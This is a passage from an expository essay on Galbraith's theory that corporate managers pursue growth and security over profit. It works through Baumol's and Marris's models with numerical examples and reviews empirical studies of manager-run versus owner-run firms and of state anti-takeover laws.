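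In a 1957 article, Galbraith argued that companies in industries with only a few large sellers keep prices steady to reduce uncertainty, and so do not charge the most profitable price. Baumol agreed that they did not maximize profit, but objected that Galbraith had explained why prices stay steady without explaining what level they stay at. In January 1958, Baumol sent Galbraith a draft proposing that managers try to maximize the dollar value of their sales. Galbraith found a contradiction in it, since Baumol treated sales as the motive when companies set prices and profit as the motive when they invest. On January 17, Baumol conceded that sales and profits could not each be more important than the other. His best generalization was that companies maximize the value of their sales as long as profit does not fall below an acceptable minimum.

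A small example makes the difference clear. Suppose a company that wants to sell Q units has to set its price at 100 − Q dollars. Each unit costs $20 to make, and the company has fixed costs of $600, such as rent, which it pays regardless of how much it sells. Its revenue is Q(100 − Q), and its profit is

Q(100 − Q) − 20Q − 600 = 1,000 − (Q − 40)².

Profit is therefore highest at 40 units and falls with each step away from that level. Revenue peaks at 50 units, because beyond that point a price cut loses more on existing sales than it gains from new ones.

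| What managers aim for | Units sold | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest profit | 40 | $60 | $2,400 | $1,000 |
| The largest revenue, with a profit of at least $975 | 45 | $55 | $2,475 | $975 |
| The largest revenue, with a profit of at least $900 or any lower amount | 50 | $50 | $2,500 | $900 |

With a profit floor of $975, managers expand until profit falls to $975. With a floor of $900 or less, they stop at 50 units, because expanding further would reduce revenue. With a floor of $1,000, they have no freedom and must maximize profit, as the dairy farmer must. The managers in this model satisfice on profit, meaning they want enough of it rather than the most possible, but they still maximize sales.

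Customers do better under the second and third policies, because they pay less and get more. This was one of the attractions for Galbraith. In a 1973 letter to the Marxist economist Paul Sweezy, he wrote that the pursuit of growth explained why the public was not in constant revolt against exploitation by monopolies.

The two theories also predict different responses to a rise in fixed costs. If the company's rent goes up by $75, a profit maximizer still sells 40 units at $60 and earns $75 less, because the rent is the same at every level of output. A sales maximizer with a profit floor of $900 would earn only $825 if it kept selling 50 units, so it has to cut output to 45 and raise its price from $50 to $55. Baumol thought his theory could explain why large companies pass higher overheads on to customers, which they can do because they had chosen not to earn as much profit as they could.

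Galbraith used a similar argument about wages, but less successfully. Large companies usually raised prices after a wage settlement, and he inferred that they could have profitably raised them earlier. That does not follow, because the settlement itself can raise the most profitable price. If higher wages raise the cost of each unit from $20 to $30, for example, that price might go from $60 to $65. A pure profit maximizer would therefore also wait for the settlement before raising its price.

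Baumol first presented the model in *On the Theory of Oligopoly*. In a reprint of the article (Baumol, 1972), he wrote that the model did not pretend to generality and matched his own "rather spotty observation" of some American companies. He had noticed that managers who were asked how business was going talked first about sales. This is evidence for the model, but managers may also mention sales first because they hear about them every week and see profit figures less often.

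The example covers a single period, whereas Galbraith's technostructure wants to keep growing. In *A Model of the "Managerial" Enterprise*, Marris (1963) replaced the level of sales with the growth rate of the company's capital. Koutsoyiannis (1975) explains that the company in Marris's model seeks the fastest balanced growth, at which demand for its products and its supply of capital increase together. This growth is limited by the size and skill of the management team and by a financial constraint that comes from the managers' wish to keep their jobs.

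To illustrate the financial limit, suppose a company has $100 million of capital, earns $10 million a year and pays for all its growth from profits. If it keeps $4 million, its capital grows by 4 percent and shareholders receive $6 million. To grow by 8 percent, it must keep $8 million. It must also find buyers for the additional output, and spending on advertising and new products to attract them might reduce its earnings to $9 million. Shareholders then receive only $1 million. They are likely to sell, and the share price may fall until an outsider can buy control cheaply, dismiss the managers and restore the dividend. Managers who want to keep their jobs will stop well short of that point.

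Marris therefore tied the minimum profit to the danger of a takeover. Galbraith cited Marris, but in 1967 he thought the largest corporations had nothing to fear from takeovers.

Baumol also revised his own model, which in 1959 had treated profit as a constraint that managers had to meet before they could pursue sales. By 1962 he was treating profit as an "instrumental variable", since it pays for the expansion that increases future sales. On this view, managers want a good deal of profit as an instrumental goal.

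### Peterson's objection

According to a footnote in Galbraith's book, the economist Shorey Peterson had already argued in *Corporate Control and Capitalism* (1965) that the need to finance growth leaves little practical difference between pursuing growth and pursuing profit, and that growth may be the best way to maximize profit in the long run. For example, a company that gives up $100 to sell 50 units today may win customers who bring in more than $100 later.

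Galbraith answered that one should judge a policy by what managers intend when they choose it rather than by its results. Over a long enough period, almost any strategy might prove to be the profitable one, but for any fixed number of years, the prices and spending that maximize growth will differ from those that maximize profit. He added that a technostructure with special reasons to avoid risk will turn down some profitable gambles.

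The first part of this reply holds for managers who plan for one year and want profit, since they will choose 40 units rather than 50. But Peterson can always suppose that the managers are planning for ten years, and outsiders seldom know how far ahead they plan. The point about risk is also less decisive than Galbraith thought. A bankrupt company earns no further profits, so even an owner who cares only about long-run profit would refuse some gambles.

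Dividends offer a better test. In *Another View of Corporate Capitalism*, a reply to Peterson, Kaysen (1965) pointed out that growth maximizers would generally keep more of their earnings and pay lower dividends than profit maximizers. If managers spend years investing retained earnings at 4 percent when shareholders could easily get 8 percent elsewhere, it is hard to believe they are pursuing long-run profit. Neither Peterson nor Galbraith could settle by argument whether managers do this, because it has to be checked against company accounts.

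Even if they do, profit maximization may be a useful assumption. A review of the second edition in The New York Review of Books argued that an economist who wants to predict how a 7 percent tax credit will affect total investment can ignore an occasional foolish or greedy executive. The review granted that Galbraith might be right that the assumption does more harm than good, but said he had offered more flair than argument.

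Galbraith later softened the contrast between growth and profit. He told Sweezy that he "didn't really intend to juxtapose growth and profit maximization" and that he gave growth the leading role because then everything fitted. This is a claim about how much growth can explain, which is weaker than saying that managers would choose growth when they know it will reduce profit.

### Why members adopt the company's goals

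The argument so far has relied on self-interest, but some employees' hopes for promotion aren't enough to make a company as large as Ford pursue growth. In chapters 11 to 14, Galbraith explained why so many people would work toward the same goals.

Galbraith began with men digging a ditch. Someone can force them to dig, which he called compulsion, or pay them. They may come to regard the group's goal as better than their own, which he called identification, a term he took from the organization theorist Herbert Simon. Or they may join in the hope of getting a ditch whose depth and direction suit them. He called this last motive adaptation and compared it to that of a cabinet officer who goes along with policies he dislikes to advance a few that he favors.

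Compulsion undermines identification and adaptation, because people who are forced to serve a goal rarely come to believe in it. Very low pay has a similar effect, since a worker who will go hungry without the job has little freedom to leave. As pay rises, this pressure fades and other motives can become more important. Galbraith concluded that the more a company pays people, the less the money matters compared with their other reasons for working.

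Galbraith pictured the corporation as a set of concentric circles. Shareholders are on the outside and care only about money. The largest shareholder in American Telephone and Telegraph was reputedly the songwriter Billy Rose, who probably felt little attachment to the company. Production workers come next, with mixed motives, then supervisors and clerks, then the specialists, and finally the top executives. Identification and adaptation grow stronger toward the center. Simon and his colleague James March had listed conditions that encourage identification, including a prestigious organization, frequent contact among its members and little competition between them. Galbraith thought large corporations met all of these conditions. He granted that only one person can get the top job, but said that everyone can be promoted in a growing company.

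His evidence for this was thin. He noted that executives complain about high taxes but usually admit to interviewers that taxes do not make them work less. He took this to mean that they do not work mainly for money. But he also pointed out that no executive can risk appearing half-hearted about the company, so a less devoted one would give the same answer.

He made a better case with two groups of engineers in California. People assume that the staff of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which a university runs for NASA, care about exploring space. Lockheed and Hughes Aircraft employed similar engineers on similar work a few miles away, and Galbraith thought it absurd to suppose that these engineers cared only about their pay. He was probably right, but an engineer can love building spacecraft without caring whether Lockheed's sales grow.

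People also tend to become attached to their own part of an organization. Galbraith learned this from a Harvard thesis about the wartime office that controlled the prices of shoe soles and heels, which he had never heard of even though he had been in charge of price control. The office's staff had tested heels on the shoes of Washington mail carriers, and the author came close to judging the whole price-control effort by how well this one office did.

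He saw such loyalty as a source of strength, because people work harder when they can influence something that seems important to them. But it also creates a difficulty for his theory, because the sales staff may want more salespeople and the laboratory staff more chemists, and neither group necessarily wants what is best for the company. Growth eases this conflict, since an expanding company can give something to every department. This may explain why the technostructure favors growth better than any shared devotion to the firm does.

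Galbraith extended the argument from the company to society with what he called the principle of consistency. The goals of members, company and society have to agree, because people identify with a company more easily if they think it serves a worthy purpose. A maker of useful drugs can count on this loyalty, while a company that exists only to enrich its owner can't. For most corporations, the worthy purpose was economic growth. An executive who increased his company's sales could believe he was also making the country more prosperous.

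In Galbraith's account, members of the technostructure take some of their goals from society, but they also encourage society to value what they already want. He suspected that they had helped to make the growth of national output the main test of a country's success, though he admitted that nobody could say how much. People had other reasons to want growth, including a shortage of goods and the fear of unemployment. He also noted that India, China and Iran had come to measure their progress in the same way. These countries had far fewer large industrial companies than the United States, so they probably valued growth more because of poverty than because of any technostructure.

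## Manager-run and owner-run firms compared: profit, growth and survival

If managers want only enough profit to keep outsiders from interfering, the companies they run should earn less than similar companies run by their owners. Economists began testing this against company accounts soon after Galbraith's book came out, and they got very different results. They had to decide how much stock gives someone control of a company and adjust for other differences that affect profit.

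### Profits under managers and under owners

The best evidence for Galbraith appeared a year after his book. *The Effect of Separation of Ownership and Control on the Performance of the Large Firm* (Monsen, Chiu and Cooley, 1968) compared 72 large industrial companies in 12 industries from 1952 to 1963. Half were owner-run, meaning one party held at least 20 percent of the voting stock, or at least 10 percent and an active role as a director or manager. The other half were manager-run, with nobody holding a block of more than 5 percent. The owner-run companies earned an average of 12.8 percent a year on their shareholders' capital, compared with 7.3 percent for the manager-run companies.

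On capital of $1 billion, that is a difference of $55 million a year. But the owners' control may not have caused the difference. Families have reason to keep their shares when a company does well and to sell when it does badly, so high profits may be what keeps owners in control. A family with most of its fortune in one company will also want a higher return than an investor who holds shares in fifty, because it is taking a bigger risk.

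Other economists found much smaller gaps. David Kamerschen, also writing in 1968, found no significant difference in profit rates between manager-run and owner-run companies among the 200 largest American non-financial corporations. In a 1970 book, reviewed by Williamson (1974) in *Book Reviews*, Robert Larner examined who controlled the 500 largest non-financial corporations in 1963, then studied their profits and the pay of chief executives at 94 large companies. He found that owner-run companies had higher profit rates, but only by about half a percentage point, and that chief executives' pay depended mainly on profit. The finding on pay conflicts with Baumol and Galbraith's view that managers gain more from a bigger company than from a more profitable one.

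John Palmer's *The Profit Performance Effects of the Separation of Ownership from Control* (1973) suggests one reason for the disagreement. Palmer studied large industrial corporations from 1961 to 1969 and found that manager-run firms earned lower profits than owner-run firms mainly when they had a lot of monopoly power. This fits Galbraith's argument, because a company with strong competitors has no more freedom than his Wisconsin dairy farmer. A sample that includes companies with strong competitors will therefore show a smaller gap than a sample made up only of companies with a lot of monopoly power.

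Demsetz and Lehn (1985), in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*, tested whether profits rose with the share of a company's stock held by its five largest shareholders, rather than sorting companies into manager-run and owner-run. That share ranged from about 1 percent to 87 percent across 511 large American corporations. The study allowed for size, risk, regulation, and spending on advertising and research. Companies with a few big shareholders earned very slightly less than others, a difference small enough to be chance. If Galbraith was right, they should have earned more.

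| Study | Companies | Years of profit data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monsen and colleagues | 72 large industrial companies | 1952–63 | Owner-run companies earned 12.8%, manager-run companies 7.3% |
| Larner | 187 large non-financial companies | 1956–62 | Owner-run companies earned about half a percentage point more |
| Kamerschen | The 200 largest non-financial companies | 1959–64 | No significant difference |
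| Demsetz and Lehn | 511 large companies, including banks and utilities | 1976–80 | No significant link between concentrated ownership and profit |

Galbraith's opponents thought this kind of evidence counted against him. Friedman (1977), in *Friedman on Galbraith and on Curing the British Disease*, said he knew of no serious scholars who had validated Galbraith's picture of the world, though he allowed there must be some exceptions. Monsen and colleagues are an exception on profits. Demsetz and Lehn's later null result is weaker than it seems, because their equation explained only about a tenth of the variation in profit rates, so a modest effect of ownership would have been hard to detect. They also looked for a steady rise or fall in profits as ownership became more concentrated. If profits rise as the largest holders' stake grows from 2 to 10 percent, then fall once those holders are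 secure enough to put their own interests first, the two effects could cancel out.

### Why owners stay at some companies and leave others

Demsetz and Lehn had expected no gap, because shareholders can choose how widely to spread a company's ownership. Someone who sells a large stake gives up some control over the managers, and will do so only for something worth at least as much, such as the safety of owning shares in many companies.

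Comparing manager-run firms with owner-run firms doesn't show what would happen if an owner-run firm lost its owner, because managers end up free of owners mostly where they can do little harm. Suppose a soup company's sales are so predictable that a large shareholder who watched its managers closely would raise profits by only $1 million a year. To have that influence, she must keep most of her fortune in the company, and she would pay $3 million a year to avoid that risk, so she sells her shares to thousands of small investors. A toy company's sales change with every Christmas, which makes it hard to tell bad management from bad luck. Close watching is worth $10 million a year there, so the owner stays.

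The ownership figures fit this account reasonably well. The five largest shareholders held more of the stock at companies with erratic returns, and less at very large companies, where a given percentage costs more to buy. At utilities, they held about 14 percentage points less than at otherwise similar companies. Demsetz and Lehn attributed this to regulators, who do some of the monitoring and leave owners fewer decisions to influence.

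Media companies, by contrast, had more concentrated ownership, with the five largest shareholders holding about 13 percentage points more of the stock. Families and individuals, rather than institutional investors, accounted for nearly all of the difference. Demsetz and Lehn suspected that some people like to own a newspaper even if it reduces their profit. They suspected the same of sports teams, which averaged about two owners with stakes of at least 10 percent, compared with fewer than 0.5 per company in their main sample.

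Owners of ordinary companies also had preferences that cost money. Walt Disney kept a large library of films off television, Charles Bluhdorn used Gulf and Western to hold shares in other companies, and Charles Black used the coffee company Chock Full O'Nuts to hold real estate. Their companies' share prices rose by 25, 42 and 22 percent respectively soon after they died. Three cases are weak evidence, but they raise a problem for every study in the table. If owners sacrifice profit too, a manager-run company could earn as much as an owner-run one without either maximizing profit.

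Demsetz and Lehn's account is weakest in assuming that shareholders weigh these costs and benefits. Founders die, and their heirs sell shares to pay taxes or settle quarrels. Managers issue new shares to buy other companies, which dilutes existing holdings. Ownership can become widely spread in these ways without anyone deciding that the managers no longer need watching.

### How much stock makes an owner

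Critics on the left objected, more basically, that owners had never lost control of many of these companies. In *Professor Galbraith and American Capitalism*, Miliband (1968), a Marxist political theorist, cited Robert Sheehan's survey in the June 1967 issue of *Fortune*. Sheehan classed about 150 of the 500 largest industrial corporations as owner-controlled, meaning that one person or family held at least 10 percent of the votes. He left out groups of associates who might control a company together, and individuals who had great influence with less than 10 percent.

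At least ten of those companies were in the top 100, so family control seems to have been much more common further down the list. Galbraith's description is therefore most accurate for the very largest companies, which he mostly wrote about.

The answer also depends heavily on how large a shareholding counts as control. Means set the minimum at about 20 percent. Don Villarejo, writing in the early 1960s, set it at 5 percent and found that directors held enough stock for working control in at least 76 of 232 large corporations. Clive Beed, an economist at the University of Melbourne, pointed out that scattered ownership may mean either that nobody can gather enough votes to control the company or that a few percent is enough. Rockefeller's costly victory with 14.5 percent of Standard Oil of Indiana suggests that a stake can be large enough to matter without giving easy control.

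In *Corporate Ownership and Control* (1974), the sociologist Maurice Zeitlin re-examined Berle and Means's figures. They had reported that 44 percent of the 200 companies were under management control, but Zeitlin noted that they had enough information to classify only 22 percent that way definitely. Among the 106 industrial companies, the figure was under 4 percent. Zeitlin argued that families hide their holdings behind trusts, holding companies and nominees, so researchers need to trace who is related to whom and which banks they use. He was right that a list of shareholders can miss a controlling family. But it is also hard to rule out a hidden family, and failing to find an owner doesn't mean there is one.

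If Miliband and Zeitlin were right, fewer companies fit Galbraith's theory than he thought. Their criticism also weakens some of the evidence against him, because counting owner-run companies as manager-run makes the measured difference in profit smaller than the real one. For example, if owner-run companies earn 3 percentage points more than manager-run ones, but families secretly direct a third of the companies that an economist has counted as manager-run, the economist will find a gap of only 2 points.

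Miliband also argued that managers had personal reasons to want profit. Frederic Donner, the chairman of General Motors, owned only 0.017 percent of its stock, but this was worth about $3.9 million, so a 10 percent rise in the share price would have made him about $390,000 richer. Of 215 top executives in another study that Miliband cited, 73 percent gained at least $50,000 from stock options during the 1950s, and 8 percent gained at least $1 million. Means's percentages leave out these sums, which make it hard to believe that top executives were indifferent to profit. The sums also gave them a reason to be cautious, since a bad year at the company would hurt an executive who had most of his wealth in it.

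None of this applies to an engineer with no shares, but Miliband denied that the engineer's wishes mattered. He thought that specialists work out how to carry out policies others have chosen, and that technical staff are least likely to have a say in a company's survival, growth and independence. He also quoted the economist James Earley, who thought that the growing use of market analysts and other specialists would make large companies better at pursuing profit. This is a good point against Galbraith, because a market researcher who correctly reports that a toaster will lose money helps the company's profits whatever she wants.

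### Telling growth-seekers from profit-seekers

Galbraith needed evidence that managers give up profit in order to grow. Lower profits at manager-run firms would not be enough, since lazy or incompetent managers would produce them too. In a letter to The New York Review of Books (1972), he called it vital to his argument that managers emphasize growth once earnings pass a certain threshold, and he credited Marris and Baumol with having shown this. The reviewer Leonard Ross answered that Berle and Means had already considered ambition as a motive, writing that one could learn more about the motives of those in control from Alexander the Great than from a petty tradesman. But Berle and Means called this conjecture, and the models of Marris and Baumol describe what growth-seeking managers would do without establishing that real managers seek growth.

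Robert Solow, one of the leading economic theorists of the time, challenged Galbraith on this in *The Public Interest*, a policy journal. Solow reviewed the book harshly in 1967, Galbraith replied in the same issue, and Marris joined in on Galbraith's side the next year. In *The truth further refined*, Solow (1968) described himself as politically biased in favor of Galbraith, so the quarrel was not between left and right.

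Solow granted that a big corporation could afford a fancy office building or a gift to charity without calculating the effect on profits. He thought the standard theory could still hold as long as companies came close to maximizing profit. It would face a serious problem only if they systematically sacrificed profit to some other goal.

It is very difficult for an outsider to see whether a company is giving up profit for sales. The company in Baumol's model sells 45 units at $55. If each unit costs $20 to make, it is giving up profit, because it would earn more by selling 40. If each unit costs $10, 45 is the most profitable number. The price and quantity are the same in both cases, so an outsider would need to know the real cost of a unit, and accountants can disagree about how much of this year's research and advertising belongs to this year's sales.

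Economists often avoid such problems by watching how a company responds to a change. In a 1971 essay, Solow found that a growth-seeking company would generally respond to changes in wages, interest rates and taxes in the same direction as a profit-seeking one. Baumol's prediction about rising rent is an exception, but it applies to a company already earning the minimum profit it must make, and outsiders seldom know what that minimum is. Solow's result supports his position more than Galbraith's, though it does not show that managers maximize profit.

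The other disputed point was whether the threat of a takeover, which Marris had built into his model, keeps managers focused on profit. That depends on what a takeover costs. Suppose shares would be worth $100 each under the most profitable policy, and a bidder would have to spend $20 a share on lawyers, bankers and the premium paid to sellers. Managers can then let the price fall to about $80 before anyone has a reason to bid. Marris could therefore accept that the stock market disciplines managers and still believe they had a lot of freedom to pursue other goals. In the 1980s, raiders targeted some of the largest American corporations, which showed that Galbraith had been wrong to think size alone protected managers from takeovers.

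Solow also doubted that a company could grow just by advertising more. He thought much advertising only cancels out a rival's, since otherwise cigarette and detergent makers could expand until their customers ran out of credit. Limited Inc's *the sovereign and the sovereign consumer* (2012), a blog post that quotes from the exchange, objects that cigarette makers did win more and more smokers for decades. Both could be right, since an industry may grow for a long time while most of each company's advertising only defends its share.

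Galbraith's reply explains why he and Solow cared so much. In Solow's economics, people know what they want, companies that maximize profit respond to those wants, and the public is better off as a result. If companies pursue their own growth and persuade people to want their products, that conclusion no longer follows. *How Does Economic Knowledge Have a Politics?* (Halsmayer and Hounshell, 2020) describes a further disagreement about method. Solow believed the new economic models allowed governments to intervene precisely, while Galbraith believed they pushed critical thinking aside and supported the ideology of growth.

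Neither man settled the factual question, and later attempts have given Galbraith little support. Chirat notes that Demsetz tried to test sales maximization statistically in 1974, and Friedman listed Demsetz among the economists whose work counted against Galbraith. One difficulty with any such test is that Galbraith made separate claims about sales and stability. *Searching for the New Industrial State* observes that he seemed to link the pursuit of sales to a company's absolute size, and stability to how few companies dominate its industry.

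Hugo Radice's 1971 study of large British companies in three industries is more damaging, because it found that the owner-run ones had grown faster as well as earning more. If managers were trading profit for growth, their companies should have grown faster. Galbraith might have answered that the owner-run companies' higher profits paid for their expansion. The Marxist economists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy, whom Miliband quoted, made almost that argument. They agreed that managers want strength, growth and size, but thought that profits become the immediate aim because they are the means to all three. Baumol held much the same view by 1962.

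Acquisitions are a better place to look for growth at shareholders' expense, because buying another company is the quickest way to get bigger. Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz, in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (2005), added up the changes in American companies' value when they announced acquisitions. From 1998 through 2001, the buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion, or 12 cents for every dollar spent. A small number of huge purchases by very highly valued companies caused the loss, and without those deals the buyers' shareholders would have gained. The losses look more like the result of a few executives wanting bigger companies, or badly misjudging a boom, than of a general policy of putting growth before profit.

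### The giants of 1967

When he published *The New Industrial State* in 1967, Galbraith had good reason to think that large corporations had made themselves secure. He noted that none of the 100 largest industrial corporations had lost money in 1957, a year of mild recession. In *Digitopoly* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans marked the book's fiftieth anniversary by comparing the ten most valuable American companies of 1967 with those of 2017. Only Exxon Mobil, the successor to Standard Oil, appears on both lists. Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook were among the newcomers.

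The list makes the danger look greater than it is, because a company can drop out of the top ten and still be healthy. But most of the ten suffered more than a lower ranking.

| Top ten company in 1967 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| AT&T | Gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 to settle a government lawsuit; one of them bought the remainder in 2005 and took the name |
| General Motors | Went bankrupt in 2009, and the government rescued it |
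| Standard Oil (New Jersey) | Became Exxon and merged with Mobil in 1999 |
| IBM | Stayed independent, but brought in a chief executive from outside in 1993 after heavy losses |
| Texaco | Merged into Chevron in 2001 |
| DuPont | Merged with Dow in 2017; the combined company split into three in 2019 |
| Sears | Merged with Kmart in 2005 and went bankrupt in 2018 |
| General Electric | Split into three companies, finishing in 2024 |
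| Gulf Oil | Sold itself to the future Chevron in 1984 to escape a hostile bidder |
| Kodak | Went bankrupt in 2012 and came out much smaller |

A friendly merger can end a technostructure just as a bankruptcy can. Gulf's technostructure lost its independence in 1984, although Gulf's oil fields and refineries, like Texaco's, continue within Chevron. A reader of Gans's article objected that the oil mergers make the turnover look greater than it was, since Gulf and Texaco still exist inside Chevron, but this is true of their oil fields and refineries, not of Gulf's independent technostructure.

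Smaller companies disappear much faster. *The Mortality of Companies* (Madeleine Daepp and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within roughly a decade, many through mergers, and old companies were no less likely to disappear than young ones. If experience at planning made a company secure, the older ones should have lasted longer.

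In a Mother Jones article defending his father's book, James K. Galbraith blamed the decline of the old giants on outside events. He described Japanese competition as one planning system moving onto the territory of another, and noted that the Reagan administration negotiated export limits rather than leaving the matter to the market. He attributed the industrial collapse of the 1980s to very high interest rates, which he said the government and the Federal Reserve used to break the power of organized labor, destroying many companies as a side effect.

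He argues persuasively that no planning by a carmaker's managers could have overcome interest rates that kept customers from borrowing. But his father had argued that large corporations planned in order to control their surroundings, and that they could rely on the state to keep demand steady. If one change of government policy could ruin so many of them, they had much less control than his father claimed. The explanation also doesn't cover Kodak or Sears, which failed decades later, after digital cameras and new kinds of retailer had taken their customers.

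Gans thought Galbraith's main mistake was assuming that shareholders would stay scattered and powerless. Large funds such as BlackRock and Vanguard came to hold much of the stock market, and private equity firms bought companies and broke up their bureaucracies. He found this ironic because Galbraith's earlier book *American Capitalism* had argued that a concentration of power on one side of the economy tends to produce another that opposes it. Gans also claimed that the most valuable companies of 2017 were no larger, relative to the economy, than those of 1967. That has since changed. Apple was worth about $800 billion when he wrote, and Nvidia passed $5 trillion in 2025.

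He did see some of what Galbraith described in the big technology companies. Critics accused all of them of serving their founders' ambitions instead of their shareholders, and their huge profits on little capital let them get away with it. This supports the idea that high earnings free the people running a company from outside control, though here those people were founders rather than committees of specialists.

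Of the three goals, growth has some support from the comparisons, mainly from a few very expensive acquisitions, but they give no good reason to think that most manager-run companies put it ahead of profit. Security is harder to judge, because a company that fails may have tried as hard as it could to survive. The record since 1967 is evidence against Galbraith's belief that large corporations had achieved security, but it doesn't show how much they wanted it. The profit studies provide almost no evidence about autonomy, because they use freedom from owners to sort companies into groups and so cannot show whether managers seek that freedom or what they would do with more of it. Answering those questions requires a case in which something other than the owners' choice suddenly made managers safer.

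## State anti-takeover laws: what managers did when shielded from owners

During the 1980s, many American states passed laws against hostile takeovers, which the target company's board opposes. In Marris's model, fear of a takeover stops managers from expanding as fast as they would like. If he was right about what managers want, companies should have grown faster once these laws protected their managers.

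### The laws and the comparison

Economists have mostly studied one kind of anti-takeover law, the business combination law. Raiders in the 1980s often borrowed the money to buy a company, then sold some of its assets to repay the loan. Under these laws, a raider who acquires a large block of shares without the board's advance approval must wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. The delay makes the takeover hard to finance, which gives the board something close to a veto. New York passed such a law in 1985. Delaware, the legal home of about half of all companies on American stock exchanges, followed in 1988, and thirty states had such laws by 1991.

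Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers want. A company comes under the takeover law of the state where it is incorporated, even if all its factories are elsewhere. A Delaware company and a California company might each own a factory in New York, for example. Both factories face the same local economy, but only the Delaware company gains protection in 1988. If the hourly wage at both factories starts at $10.00 and over the next few years rises to $10.60 at the Delaware company's factory and $10.50 at the other, the economists would attribute the extra 10 cents to the law. They made this kind of comparison for about 1,000 companies from 1976 to 1995, using census records of individual manufacturing plants.

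| What Bertrand and Mullainathan measured | Change after a company gained protection |
|---|---|
| Wages of production workers | Up about 1% |
| Pay in head offices and other support offices | Up about 4% |
| Number of staff in those offices | Up roughly 10% |
| Chance of closing or selling a plant in a given year, normally about 9% | Down about 2 percentage points |
| Rate of building or buying plants, normally 6–7% a year | Down 1–2 percentage points |
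| Capital spending at existing plants | No significant change |
| Company's number of plants, workforce and output | No significant change |
| Productivity compared with other plants in the industry | Down about one percentile |
| Return on capital, normally about 21% | Down about 0.8 percentage points |

### Fewer new plants

The drop in plant closures fits two motives. Managers who want a bigger company would keep their old plants, and so would managers who want to avoid trouble, because closing a plant means laying people off, facing the union and disappointing the people who run it. The drop in openings fits only the second motive. Managers who want a bigger company would open more plants, but managers who want to avoid trouble would open fewer, since somebody has to find a good project, learn an unfamiliar business and perhaps upset the balance of power among the company's executives.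 Bertrand and Mullainathan called this preference for avoiding trouble the "quiet life", after the economist John Hicks, who wrote in 1935 that a quiet life is the best of all monopoly profits.

The protected companies built and bought fewer plants, and they did not spend more on the plants they had. This is a problem for Marris as well as Galbraith, because in Marris's theory, managers can safely cut the dividend and build more plants once a law keeps raiders away.

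A defender of Galbraith could answer that growth had been a defense against takeover, since a larger company costs more to buy. If managers had been expanding to keep raiders away, a law that kept raiders away would remove that reason to expand. On this reading, growth was an instrumental goal that served security, and we should expect fewer plant openings after the law passed. The plant records can't show whether managers opened fewer plants for this reason or because they preferred a quiet life. But this reading doesn't save Galbraith's own account, because his main reasons for growth were promotions and protection against layoffs, and the specialists would still have wanted both after the law passed.

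The growth of head offices is closer to what Galbraith described. Many members of the technostructure work in these offices, where staff numbers and pay rose after the laws passed. Bertrand and Mullainathan called this the only active empire building they found. But Galbraith expected the technostructure to expand by increasing sales, and sales did not increase. The office data are also much more limited than the plant data. They cover only four years between 1977 and 1992 and do not record where the offices were, so the economists could not adjust for local conditions. The increase in staff is only marginally significant after they adjust for the company's sales.

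Some of the plant results are shaky too. Plant openings were unusually high in the year before a law took effect, which suggests something else was already changing at these companies. The fall in return on capital nearly disappears when the economists allow large and small plants to follow different trends.

In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, Giroud and Mueller (2009) found that after the laws, operating performance fell and wages and overhead costs rose, but only in industries with little competition. This matches Palmer's finding that manager-run firms earned less mainly when they had a lot of monopoly power.

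### Buying other companies for safety

Gormley and Matsa's *Playing it safe?* (2016) found that after the laws passed, managers also used their freedom to make their companies less likely to fail, even at a cost to shareholders. One way was to buy companies in other industries. If a snowmobile maker buys a lawnmower maker, a warm winter is less likely to bankrupt it. This helps the chief executive, whose job depends on that one company, but does little for shareholders, who could spread the risk themselves by buying stock in both companies.

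In a 2014 draft of the article, Gormley and Matsa reported that protected companies made 27 percent more acquisitions than unprotected ones in the same state and industry. About two-thirds of the additional acquisitions were in industries new to the buyer. The protected companies also held 13 percent more cash, and their share prices became about 5 percent less volatile. Shareholders disliked the acquisitions, and the buyer's shares fell by an average of 1.2 percent, adjusted for market movements, when it announced one.

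These acquisitions made the companies bigger, but the executives who made them wanted safety. Gormley and Matsa separated the desire for safety from the desire for growth by looking at which companies did the buying. An executive who wants a bigger company will buy most when it has plenty of spare cash and little debt, while one who fears bankruptcy has most reason to buy when cash is short and debt is high. After the laws passed, companies with above-average debt made 30 percent more purchases in other industries, and companies with below-average cash flow made about 25 percent more. Purchases did not increase at companies with low debt or at those with high cash flow.

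This is the behavior Galbraith predicted when he said that the technostructure puts avoiding losses ahead of maximizing profit. But the motive may have been more personal than he thought. The increase came only at companies where managers held an above-average share of the stock, and it was strongest where the chief executive was under 55. These managers had a lot of their own money in the company or many years of their careers ahead of them. Managers who made more acquisitions after a law passed were also less likely to lose their jobs over the next ten years, though they may have been better managers to begin with. Managers' concern for their own money and jobs could explain these findings without a group of specialists trying to protect its power to make decisions.

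The two studies disagree about acquisitions. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that protected companies bought fewer plants and showed no sign of diversifying. Gormley and Matsa blamed the statistical methods of earlier studies, which had adjusted for things the laws could change, such as a company's size. The plant records also cover only manufacturing, so a carmaker's purchase of an insurance company would not appear in them. Managers probably took things easy at some companies and made acquisitions at others. Gormley and Matsa found that profitability tended to fall at companies with little debt or little managerial ownership, as one would expect if managers with less to fear made less effort.

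### Whether the laws protected anyone

All of this assumes that the laws made managers safer. Karpoff and Wittry (2018) argued in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* that economists had misread the legal situation, and that the mistake affected many studies beyond Bertrand and Mullainathan's, since at least 78 other articles and working papers had followed theirs in using anti-takeover laws.

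One mistake was to treat all the years before the business combination laws as unprotected. By 1981, thirty-eight states had adopted an earlier, very strong kind of anti-takeover law, and the Supreme Court effectively struck all of these laws down in June 1982. Massachusetts, for example, protected its companies from 1976 to 1982 and passed its business combination law in 1989, so a study that treats them as unprotected from 1976 to 1989 is wrong about nearly half of that period. This mistake affects Bertrand and Mullainathan's plant results less than most. For a different reason, they had repeated their main tests using only data from 1987 onward, and they still found fewer plant openings, fewer closures and lower productivity.

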